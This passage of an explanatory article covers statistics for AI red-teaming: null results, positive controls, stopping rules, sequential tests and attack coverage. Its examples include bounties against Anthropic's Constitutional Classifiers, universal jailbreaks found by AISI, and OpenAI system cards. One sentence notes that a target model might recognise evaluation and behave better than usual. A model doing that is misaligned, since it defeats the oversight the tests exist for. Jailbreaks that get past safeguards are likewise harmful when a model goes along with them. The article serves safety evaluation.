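How far the odds that a system is unsafe need to fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, a null result must cut them by a factor of 100 to justify release. The invented category has enough attempts to cut the odds by a factor of 10 if the harm rate is 1 in 100, but too few even to halve them if the rate is 1 in 1,000.

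Kaur uses these figures to argue against dismissing null results altogether. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful output. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, because the unsafe system would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts and the acceptable one between two and three. If the question is instead whether the system can produce the harm at all, one reproducible example nearly settles it, while a null result hardly affects the answer.

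### The whole campaign as one trial

Kaur's sample sizes apply to independent prompts. Human testers build on their earlier attempts, so Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If a single campaign finds nothing, the zero-success formula puts the upper bound on such a campaign's chance of success at 95%, which is too high to be of much use.

The likelihood ratio can still be informative. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After *n* independent campaigns without a success, the likelihood ratio is

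[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

The next table shows how one campaign that finds nothing changes the estimate of someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the system was unsafe. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Chance of success against an unsafe system (q₁) | Chance of success against an acceptable system (q₀) | Belief that the system is unsafe after one null result |
|---|---|---|
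| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 20% | 2% | 45% |

In the top row, one campaign that finds nothing cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. In the third row, the campaign is as likely to break an acceptable system as an unsafe one, so finding nothing is not evidence for either.

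The bottom row shows what happens when the testers would probably have found nothing even if the system were unsafe. Because 1 − q₀ can't be more than 1, the likelihood ratio for one campaign can't be less than 1 − q₁. If q₁ is 20%, a null result can reduce the odds that the system is unsafe by at most a fifth, even if the campaign would never succeed against an acceptable system. A null result is therefore strong evidence only if the campaign would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system.

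A campaign's length still matters when the campaign counts as one trial. A team with 10,000 attempts should have a better chance of breaking an unsafe system than a team with 100, so the extra attempts raise q₁. Kaur's rule only prevents an analyst from entering 10,000 as *n*. It also allows more than one trial when testers work in isolation, so the empty category in the invented campaign could count as five trials.

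### Testing the testers with a positive control

A positive control is a system that the organiser knows to be weak. Running the same campaign against it shows whether the testers, time, tools and judge are enough to find a weakness when one exists. The share of independent runs that succeed is an estimate of q₁.

In the invented campaign, the company could give five similar testers 150 attempts each against a weakened version of the assistant. If all five succeeded, the zero-success formula, applied to failures instead of successes, would give a lower bound of 0.05^(1/5), or 55%, on each tester's chance of success, q₁. If only 5% of testers would break an acceptable system, the null result from the original five testers would cut the odds that the real system was unsafe by a factor of about 40. If only one of the five broke the weakened version, the best estimate of q₁ would be 20%, and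 the same null result would cut the odds by a factor of only 2.4.

The control should be about as weak as the least serious case the organiser would want to catch. Testers will quickly break a model with no safeguards, but that shows little more than that the judge can recognise a success. The organiser should also hide which system is the control, because testers may try harder if they know a target can be broken.

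Software engineers similarly plant known defects to see whether their checks catch them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes such an exercise on a system for verifying software. The automatic checks accepted all seven planted tests that didn't really test anything. After the developers added a new check, the system rejected all seven. Without the planted defects, the developers could have mistaken the earlier passes for evidence that the software was sound.

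Kaur notes that AI developers routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never report how often testers break them. Even with a good control, the testers' success rate may overstate their chance of exposing the real target if the target recognises that it is under evaluation and behaves better than usual. Estimating q₀ is harder still, because the organiser needs a system already known to be acceptable.

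These difficulties limit the use of Kaur's formulas. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so the answers depend mainly on the numbers that analysts put in. The harm rates are assumptions, and the preprint doesn't estimate q₁ or q₀ for any real campaign. The answers also depend on how an acceptable system is defined. With an unsafe harm rate of 1 in 1,000, cutting the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of ten takes 4,602 trials if the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate, but about 2,560 if it is a tenth.

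### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic has published several campaigns against one family of safeguards, so readers can compare null results with what later testers found. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes models that monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block harmful material. The developers trained these classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. They wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a system's safeguards across many harmful requests.

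Anthropic and HackerOne invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. From usage logs and a survey, they estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer on a list of expected details.

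None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions. If the 183 active participants count as independent trials, the upper bound on the share who would succeed is 1.6%. This bound applies to people recruited in this way who spend about 26 hours each on average, and a rate that low could still mean many successes if thousands of people try.

The null result also depends on a narrow definition of success. Nine reports answered more than six of the questions to the required standard. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reply in part that many high-scoring answers were long or vague and matched the list without being much use to an attacker. If so, the scoring made the system look weaker than it was.

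They also set aside one report that initially appeared to answer everything. A fault in the deployment had let participants see up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier flagged an output. Excluding the report makes sense in a test of the classifier, but someone attacking the whole system could have used the fault.

More importantly, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A system that refused everything would resist every jailbreak, so the prototype's resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence that a more usable version would resist them too.

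The campaign had no positive control, although a later experiment partly serves as one. The researchers tested a random 10% of the participants' prompts on other versions of the system. About 16% worked on a model with no safety training, 14% on a model with ordinary safety training and 0.5% with both classifiers switched on. The judge could therefore recognise successes, and the classifiers blocked most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. But nobody had tried to build a universal jailbreak against the weaker versions, so the experiment doesn't show how likely these participants were to find one.

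### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system guarded by Constitutional Classifiers. The company included the results in its announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

| | Bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
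| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Feedback | Usually one resubmission after learning which answers had passed | An automatic grader |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

In Anthropic's demonstration, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another had come close. If the company had stopped on the fifth day, it would have reported a null result even though most of the planned testing time had passed.

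The demonstration doesn't prove the bounty's result wrong, because the two tests used different questions and probably different systems. Sharma and colleagues had also developed a less restrictive version, which focused on chemical weapons and added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The demonstration had the same focus, though the announcement doesn't specify which version people attacked. The demonstration's grader also gave participants much faster feedback than real attackers would get.

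Chance could have produced the difference even between identical systems. One success among 339 participants is a rate of 0.3%, and at that rate a group of 183 would find nothing 58% of the time. The 339 may also leave out many people who tried and failed, since Anthropic's chart gives 339 as the number who passed the first question.

Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak. That matches the result of the demonstration, but Sharma and colleagues report that participants in the original bounty found none.

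### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four systems with similar bounties. The first was a new implementation of the earlier design. The others used classifiers that evaluate each output together with the input that produced it, which makes coded language easier to detect. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

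| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single combined classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking the production system. It refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so its result is more relevant to ordinary use than the 2025 prototype's.

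The campaign against the earlier design is a rough positive control because it shows that bounty participants could find universal jailbreaks when the system was weak enough. They found four in 695,000 queries. If discoveries occurred independently at that rate, 198,000 queries would produce none 32% of the time, so the null result is only weak evidence that the production system is more robust.

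The high-risk vulnerabilities provide a little more evidence. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found between three and four on average in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The production system had the lowest observed rate of the four, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust. But a 95% interval for its rate, based on a single vulnerability, includes the rates for all three other systems.

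The comparison isn't strictly controlled either, because the researchers changed the bounty between systems. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000, gave participants sample questions with scoring guides, and paid relatively more for attacks that worked on many questions. These changes should have helped people find universal jailbreaks, which would make the later null results more impressive, but the new questions may also have been harder.

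The two-stage system shows how a stronger null result can still mislead. If universal jailbreaks had occurred at the earlier design's rate, the 569,000 queries to this system would have had only a 4% chance of producing none. But in a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues say that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The null result may have accurately reflected what bounty participants could do, but it didn't apply to other attackers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also reported finding universal jailbreaks against deployed Constitutional Classifiers.

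A similar dispute followed the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, Anthropic said that an external bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Even if such jailbreaks were as common as in the 2025 demonstration, about one in 3,700 hours, 1,000 hours of testing would find none about three times in four. Within days, the well-known red teamer Pliny the Liberator announced that he had got past the safeguards. Anthropic replied, as Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek*, that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Whether he had disproved the bounty's null result depended on how harmful an answer had to be to count.

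## When should a campaign stop?

Testing may end because time ran out or because of what the testers found. The usual formulas for confidence intervals and upper bounds assume that the organiser fixed the number of attempts in advance. If the decision to stop depends on the results, those formulas can give badly wrong answers, even when every attempt is independent and the judge makes no mistakes.

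The condition that ends testing is called a stopping rule. Six are common.

| Testing ends when | Likely effect on the reported success rate |
|---|---|
| A fixed period is over | Little, if results don't change how many attempts people make |
| Testers have used a budget of hours or attempts | Little or none |
| The prize pool is empty | Slightly too high, because the last attempt is always a success |
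| Someone makes a first serious finding | Much too high |
| Testers have found nothing new for a while | Usually too low |
| The release date arrives | Little, unless the company moves the date in response to results |

### The rules in practice

A fixed period is easy to plan and sell. HackerOne, for example, sells packages of 15 or 30 days. Anthropic's public demonstration in 2025 ran from 3 to 10 February. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions during it and that four teams earned a total of $55,000.

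Setting a fixed number of attempts suits testing in which each result takes a lot of effort to judge. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that people who test AI systems often examine only 10 to 50 cases. These testers also tend to choose the cases, and how many to examine, as results come in, so the number may not really be fixed.

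Prizes can end a campaign before its official closing date. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes an OpenAI bounty for GPT-5.5 with testing from 28 April to 27 July. The main prize was $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer a full set of five biology questions. Once someone wins a prize like that, only smaller awards remain and many testers may leave. Organisers should therefore record how much testing people do each week, because a campaign open for three months may have had only a few weeks of serious effort.

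Stopping at the first serious finding makes sense if the company only wants to know whether a system is ready for release. But the first finding may come from the system's weakest area. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that testers needed about five hours to jailbreak a model on a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. A campaign covering both that stopped at its first success would probably end within minutes and show almost nothing about the biological safeguards. Organisers can avoid this by applying the stopping rule to each category separately.

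Stopping after a period without new findings is a familiar idea in fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to make it fail. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* suggests ending a fuzzing campaign when the estimated chance that the next input will reveal something new is too low. This is reasonable for a program that generates its inputs in the same way throughout. But a human team may stop finding new failures because it has run out of ideas, because its members are tired, or because they are working on a harder attack that will take another week.

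### What developers disclose

In its system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report on the model, OpenAI says that four private red-teaming firms tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. The company made repairs during that time and says it had mitigated all the firms' findings before launch. Its account of the testing doesn't include a stopping rule.

AISI also tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response to the findings. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, often within hours, so a company that stopped only after a period without new jailbreaks would have kept testing. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate these jailbreaks by launch, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

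Testing of the previous model, GPT-5.5, ended similarly. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. If a campaign ends with a repair, its results describe the system as it was before the repair.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private firms found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria, which required an attack to get past its policies without making the model much less capable. The section on this testing omits the number of days, hours or attempts and the reason the testing ended. Readers therefore can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of successful jailbreaks or tell whether the firms had finished or run out of time.

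OpenAI reports that one measured part of its automated testing of Astra used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, compared with more than 700,000 for GPT-5.6. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the testing was less thorough. It excludes the computing used by the attacking models, OpenAI says its methods had become more efficient, and hours of computing are a poor measure of the number of independent attacks.

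Compliance with official frameworks doesn't explain these choices. HackerOne says its engagements can provide evidence for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act, but it presents their length as a feature of its service and doesn't cite a length requirement in either document. NIST's general advice to use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions seems to cover stopping rules, because the same data can support different conclusions depending on the rule used.

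### Stopping at a success

Suppose that testing ends at the first success and the organiser reports one success in *N* attempts, or 1/*N*. If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the first success comes on attempt *n* with probability p(1 − p)^(n − 1). Adding up the possible reported rates, each multiplied by its probability, gives an average of

p × [1 + (1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)²/3 + …] = −p ln p / (1 − p)

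If the true success rate is 1% and each campaign stops at its first success, the average reported rate is about 4.7%. Most of this error comes from campaigns that succeed early. About one campaign in ten succeeds within its first ten attempts and reports a rate of 10% or more. A campaign that needs 400 attempts reports 0.25%, which is only 0.75 percentage points too low, so late successes do little to offset early ones.

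The problem is much smaller when an organiser pools the attempts of many testers. Suppose that each of the 40 testers in the invented campaign had a 1% chance of success on every attempt and stopped at the first success or after 150 attempts. Together they would have, on average, about 31 successes in 3,100 attempts, so the pooled rate would be close to 1%. The average of the 40 individual rates would be about 4.6%. This is a good reason to distrust averages across testers who could stop once they succeeded.

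Waiting for more successes also reduces the overestimate. Suppose the true success rate is 1%. If a campaign ends at its fifth success, the average reported rate is about 1.25%. If a prize pool pays for exactly 40 successes, the average is about 1.03%. An organiser who stops at the *r*th success after N attempts can remove this bias by reporting (r − 1)/(N − 1) instead of r/N, provided r is at least two.

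Testers can also report the time until the first success without converting it into a rate. AISI's six hours for GPT-5.5 is an example. But a single time gives a very imprecise estimate of the average. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, one jailbreak that took six hours would give a 95% interval for the average time of 1.6 to 240 hours.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. If each figure came from one jailbreak and the chance of success per hour were constant, two equally resistant models would show a difference at least that large about 5% of the time. Times for experts who work methodically probably vary less than a constant chance implies, so the evidence that the models differ may be stronger than this calculation suggests. Repeating the test with several separate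 teams would show how much their times vary.

### Waiting for a quiet spell

A long run without a success can occur by chance even when a system is vulnerable. In a campaign of fixed length, 299 attempts without a success rule out a true success rate of 1%, with at most a 5% chance of error. An organiser might therefore decide to stop whenever testers fail 299 times in a row.

The 5% limit applies only to the first 299 attempts, but the organiser is now waiting for such a run to begin anywhere in the campaign. If the true rate is 1%, it would take about 1,900 attempts on average for one to appear, and a campaign of 6,000 attempts would contain at least one about 97% of the time. The organiser would nearly always find what looked like strong evidence for the false conclusion that the rate was below 1%.

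Using all the data, including successful attacks before the quiet spell, would make the mistake less severe but would not remove it, because the campaign always ends when recent results look unusually good.

### Checking the results repeatedly

The same problem arises if an analyst repeatedly runs an ordinary statistical test and stops when the result looks convincing. Suppose a company correctly claims a success rate of 1%, and the analyst checks at equal intervals whether the data contradict the claim. A single test at the 95% level will wrongly reject the claim 5% of the time, and the chance of at least one false alarm rises with more checks. The figures below are for the standard test based on a normal distribution.

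| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Each additional check raises the chance that the observed rate will be far from the true one on at least one check. This chance rises more slowly than it would with separate experiments, because later checks include the earlier data. But Zhou and colleagues note that an analyst who checks continuously, with no limit on the amount of data, is certain to reject a true claim eventually.

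Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness. *CELEUS* (2026), which proposes a method for evaluating language models, warns that an interval designed for a fixed set of samples can become invalid if the evaluator keeps updating it and uses it to decide when to stop.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. Tava trained one language model to attack another and measured whether its attacks became less varied. The main criterion was that the whole 95% interval for diversity should fall below 75% of the starting level. At the second formal check, one of the three runs missed this threshold by 0.004. All three passed at the third check, and training ended there.

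Tava considered the budget when deciding to stop, but had also seen interim results that were below the threshold in every run. Diversity fluctuated, and in one run it rose from 66% back to 83% within two updates, so stopping at a low point could exaggerate the decline. Tava discloses this and calls the intervals "nominal", meaning that their actual coverage may not be 95%. Before training, Tava also set a separate rule for ending runs that had clearly broken down, but no run triggered it.

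Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem by planning a limited number of checks and using a stricter threshold at each. For example, with five equally spaced checks, testing at about the 98.4% confidence level each time keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. This would work for a red-team campaign with weekly reviews, provided the organiser follows the schedule. If a manager adds a check after a bad day, the 5% figure may no longer hold.

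### Wald's sequential test

An organiser who wants to check after every attempt can use the sequential likelihood-ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. Suppose that a company would accept a success rate of 0.5% but not one of 2%. After each attempt, the analyst calculates how much more probable the results so far would be at the lower rate:

R = (0.995 / 0.98)^(failures) × (0.005 / 0.02)^(successes)

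The ratio *R* starts at 1. Each failed attack multiplies it by about 1.015, and each successful one divides it by four. If the company will tolerate a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a system whose true rate is 2%, it can stop and rule out that rate when *R* reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

Without any successes, this takes 198 attempts. Each success then requires about 91 more failed attacks to make up for it.

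| Successes so far | Failed attacks needed to rule out a 2% rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 198 |
| 1 | 289 |
| 2 | 380 |
| 5 | 654 |

The five testers who found nothing in the invented campaign made 750 attempts in total. If the test's assumptions held, the organiser could have used this test to stop them after 198 attempts and move the other 552 to another category.

The threshold works because *R* behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the true rate is 2%, each attempt has a 98% chance of multiplying *R* by 0.995/0.98 and a 2% chance of multiplying it by 0.005/0.02. The average multiplier is 0.995 + 0.005 = 1. A gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, whatever rule he uses to decide when to stop. Zhou and colleagues call this approach "testing by betting". The analyst can check *R* as often as she likes, because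 the 5% limit covers every possible stopping time.

This freedom requires more attempts. A test with a fixed number of attempts could rule out a 2% rate after 149 failures, 49 fewer than the sequential test needs. The sequential test could also reach its threshold in 149 attempts if it compared 2% with a rate of exactly zero, but a single success would then reduce *R* to zero permanently. Comparing 2% with 0.5% takes longer when no attempt succeeds, but allows *R* to recover after a success.

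The test is slow when the true rate lies between the two rates. At a true rate of 0.5%, it takes about 370 attempts on average to rule out 2%. At 1%, it takes about 2,500, because the occasional successes nearly cancel out the slow growth in *R* from failures. An organiser should therefore set a maximum number of attempts and report the result as inconclusive if *R* hasn't reached 20 by then.

The analyst can also use 1/*R*, which measures the evidence for 2% over 0.5%. Each successful attack multiplies this ratio by four, so it reaches 20 if three succeed before 77 have failed. The company could then stop testing and start repairing the system.

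These error limits are separate from how much someone should change their mind. The likelihood ratios that Kaur uses to update the odds depend only on the recorded outcomes, so 750 failures have the same effect whether the organiser planned 750 attempts or stopped because of something in the results. Statisticians disagree about which approach should guide decisions. A developer that wants to limit how often it wrongly clears a system over many releases needs the error limit, so it must know the stopping rule.

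### Confidence sequences

Wald's test compares two rates, but organisers often want a range of plausible rates. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every attempt, with at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has that guarantee only at a single, fixed sample size. Darling and Robbins introduced confidence sequences in the 1960s, and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Robbins's work alongside recent methods for evaluating AI systems.

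A simple way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against every possible rate at once and discard any rate when the bet against it reaches 20. If each bet spreads its stake evenly over all the alternatives from 0% to 100%, then after *k* successes in *n* attempts the interval contains every *p* for which

(n + 1) × P(K = k) > 0.05

where P(K = k) is the binomial probability. The analyst recalculates the interval after each attempt and can stop at any time.

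With 60 successes in 6,000 independent attempts, as in the invented campaign, the confidence sequence gives an interval of 0.55% to 1.64%, about twice as wide as the ordinary interval of 0.75% to 1.25%. For the category with no successes in 750 attempts, it gives an upper bound of 1.3%, compared with 0.40% when the number of attempts is fixed in advance.

Much of that second increase comes from spreading the stake over high rates that nobody expected. Betting on a rate of 0.5% throughout, as in Wald's test, would lower the bound to 0.90%. The organiser must choose the bet before seeing the results of the attempts it applies to. If the organiser is certain that the campaign will have exactly 750 attempts, the ordinary interval is better because it is narrower.

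### When testers learn

Wald's test remains valid under some kinds of dependence that would invalidate an ordinary interval. Suppose testers learn from one another, so the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. If that chance, given everything that has happened so far, is always at least 2%, the average multiplier for *R* is never more than 1. Each game is then fair or unfavorable to the gambler, so the chance that *R* ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%.

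This makes the test useful for an adaptive campaign, but it changes what a clean result rules out. The result is evidence against testers having had at least a 2% chance of breaking the system on every attempt, but much weaker evidence against their being able to break it only after practice.

Suppose that testers have no chance of success in their first 100 attempts because they are still learning how the system works, and a 2% chance on each later attempt. The first 100 failures are certain, but they still raise *R* to about 4.6. The gambler then starts the fair game with $4.60 instead of $1, which raises the chance of eventually reaching $20 from 5% to about 23%. If the testers needed 198 attempts to learn, the test would clear the system every time.

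Weak testers cause the same problem for longer, because their chance of success may stay near zero for the whole campaign. No stopping rule can correct for that, so the organiser still needs a positive control.

A campaign can stop early because it has found a serious weakness, but not because it seems unlikely to find one. Zhou and colleagues consider an auditor who has *m* attempts to find a weakness. An auditor who will succeed only near the end can have exactly the same results up to that point as one who never will, so any test that cleared the system early in the second case would also clear it in the first. They prove that a test with a 5% error limit therefore has at most a 5% chance of clearing even a sound system before attempt *m*.

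Their solution is to start the test for clearance only when the budget has run out. In the invented campaign, the organiser might treat each tester's first 50 attempts as practice. That would set aside 250 of the 750 attempts in the empty category, and *R* would start at 1 after them. If the next 198 attempts all failed, the organiser could rule out a 2% rate for testers who had practised that much. The organiser should choose the length of the practice period in advance, perhaps from earlier campaigns, because choosing it afterwards would be another way of stopping on the results.

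Learning also makes it harder to detect weaknesses, because the auditor's early unsuccessful attempts use up the stake that the analyst has bet on the system being unsafe. Zhou and colleagues divide the stake among many possible starting points, so that some of it remains when the auditor begins to find failures. They tested this on a simulated system that performed badly on some chemistry questions. Of the methods that let the auditor learn during testing, the one that combined a divided stake with bets adjusted to the observed failure rate detected the problem most often.

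In the same experiment, auditors that followed a fixed plan often passed systems that had a real weakness. If an auditor had the location of the weakness, 15 to 25 observations were sometimes enough to establish that the weakness existed. Most red-team campaigns would need more, because the experiments dealt with failures far more common than 1%. The auditors were also programs, so it is not yet known how well the method works with human testers.

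Repairs during a campaign change the system being tested, as happened when OpenAI responded to findings in its testing of GPT-5.6. Failed attacks on one version can't be assumed to count towards clearing the next, because a repair can introduce new weaknesses. The safest approach is to reset *R* to 1 after each repair and leave time before release for at least 198 more attempts, plus any practice the testers need on the new version.

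## How much of the range of possible attacks has been covered?

A completed campaign can still miss whole kinds of attack. Organisers use "coverage" for two measures of how thoroughly they have searched. Coverage of a plan is the share of the listed attacks that testers have tried, which an organiser can count from the log. Coverage of what exists is the share of the system's weaknesses that testers have found, which an organiser can only estimate because nobody knows how many weaknesses there are.

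### A grid of planned attacks

Suppose the company in the invented campaign plans its testing around four features of an attack.

| Feature | Options in the plan |
|---|---|
| Harm category | The campaign's eight categories |
| Attack type | Direct request, role play, instruction hidden in an uploaded file |
| Language | English, Spanish |
| Access | Chat window, API |

Each combination of options is one cell, so the grid has 8 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 cells. If testers choose freely among the 12 cells in one harm category, their 750 attempts might fall like this:

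| Attack type | English, chat | English, API | Spanish, chat | Spanish, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 210 | 90 | 40 | 12 |
| Role play | 240 | 70 | 25 | 0 |
| Hidden instruction | 45 | 15 | 3 | 0 |

The organiser should set a minimum number of attempts before counting a cell as covered, because three attempts at hiding an instruction in a Spanish file will rarely reveal anything. The organiser can base that minimum on a success rate that the campaign ought not to miss. If the true rate in a cell is 5%, 59 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success. Testers have tried ten of the 12 cells (83%), but only four cells meet that standard.

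Spreading the campaign's 6,000 attempts evenly over the whole grid would give each cell 62 or 63, which is just enough. Detecting a rate of 1% would take 299 attempts per cell, or 28,704 in total. Adding a third language would increase the number of cells from 96 to 144 and leave about 42 of the 6,000 attempts for each.

An organiser can learn more from the same attempts by also looking at pairs of features. If the attempts are spread evenly, each combination of harm category and language receives 375, and if none of them succeeds, the upper bound on that combination's average success rate is 0.8%. These attempts would probably expose a weakness that affects all Spanish requests about one kind of harm, but they could still miss one confined to a single cell.

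The minimum should also include a number of testers, because attempts by the same person resemble each other. In the invented campaign, each of the five testers in a category could make 12 or 13 attempts in every cell, if they all speak both languages.

Some coverage measures leave out effort. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by counting how many of six threat categories a run "activates". If a category counts only when an attack in it succeeds, the invented campaign would score seven out of eight, and the category with 750 failed attempts would look the same as an untested one.

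### How STAR assigned its testers

In January 2024, Google DeepMind tested a way of spreading testers over a grid of possible attacks. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes how 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a language model, following instructions generated by a program. Each set of instructions had up to five parameters. The program randomly chose a safety policy rule for the tester to break, a level of adversariality (low, medium or high) and a use case to imitate, such as searching for information. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also chose a demographic group to target. Testers chose the last parameter, the topic, themselves, but had to do so before they started.

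Testers were paid for their time, so they had no reason to rush. Half of the attacks on a demographic group came from members of that group, because the researchers expected them to know the relevant stereotypes better.

Random assignment stops people from drifting towards their favourite attacks, but it gives some cells fewer attempts than others. If a program randomly assigned the 6,000 attempts in the invented campaign, the least-tested of the 96 cells would typically get only about 44. An organiser who wants at least 59 attempts in every cell can instead list each cell the same number of times and shuffle the list.

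Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR with Anthropic's earlier crowdworker attacks and the DEF CON event. They used software to map equal-sized samples of conversations by meaning, then divided the map into 20 groups. The largest groups of STAR conversations concerned gender and race bias, racism, and medical topics, which matched the instructions. This is good evidence that such instructions can steer testers.

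The evidence that STAR's coverage was more even is weaker. Weidinger and colleagues judged from the map that STAR's conversations clustered less, but by their own counts the three largest groups contain 56% of them, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. STAR's instructions concentrated the testing where the researchers wanted it, and a campaign with a broader plan might have spread its testing more evenly.

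### Categories nobody listed

The same map included real conversations in which users had flagged something undesirable. About 13% of these conversations belonged to a group about image analysis and software. That group contained no conversations from STAR, one from Anthropic's exercise and 11 from DEF CON. Many of the users may have been complaining about unhelpful answers, and STAR set out to test only a safety policy, so its absence from the group doesn't mean that it failed. But testers could have filled every cell of STAR's grid without learning anything about the problems in that group.

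Coverage is calculated as a share of the cells in the test plan, so filling every cell doesn't show that the plan included every category of attack. The company in the invented campaign could drop Spanish, which would halve the number of cells, and report higher coverage after less varied testing. If OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with a grid that listed only kinds of harmful text, testers could have completed it without hearing the model imitate a user's voice.

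An organiser can get some warning of gaps in the plan by setting aside part of the budget, perhaps 600 of the 6,000 attempts, for testers to use as they like. If many of their successes fit no cell, the plan needs new categories. STAR collected a little of this information by asking testers whether the model had broken any rule besides the assigned one. Testers could also record that a conversation had mentioned age, disability, religion or sexual orientation, which the instructions did not target. Even if every success fits a cell, the testers may have missed the same attacks as the planners.

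### Borrowing from ecology

Ecologists can't catch every insect in a rainforest, so they catch a sample, identify each insect's species and use the counts to estimate how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing. It treats each input that a fuzzer generates as a captured insect and each distinct path through the program as a species. In a red-team campaign, each successful attack would be an insect and the technique behind it would be the species.

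The methods assume that the rare species in a sample contain most of the information about the species missing from it. Few common species can remain unseen if almost every species has turned up many times, but if many have turned up only once, the sample has probably missed others that are equally rare by chance. Ecologists call a species that appears once a singleton and one that appears twice a doubleton. The invented campaign has 12 singletons and 4 doubletons among its 22 techniques.

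#### The chance that the next success is new

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of observations. The Fuzzing Book traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on German naval codes in the Second World War. In the invented campaign, 12 techniques appeared exactly once among 60 successes, so the estimated chance that the next success uses a new technique is 12/60, or 20%.

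To see why this works, imagine removing one of the 60 successes and asking whether its technique appears among the other 59. For the 12 singletons it doesn't, so 12 of the 60 successes would have been new if they had come last. More formally, suppose technique *i* accounts for a share pᵢ of all successes. It appears exactly once in *n* successes with probability n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1). Adding this up over all techniques and dividing by *n* gives

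p₁(1 − p₁)^(n − 1) + p₂(1 − p₂)^(n − 1) + …

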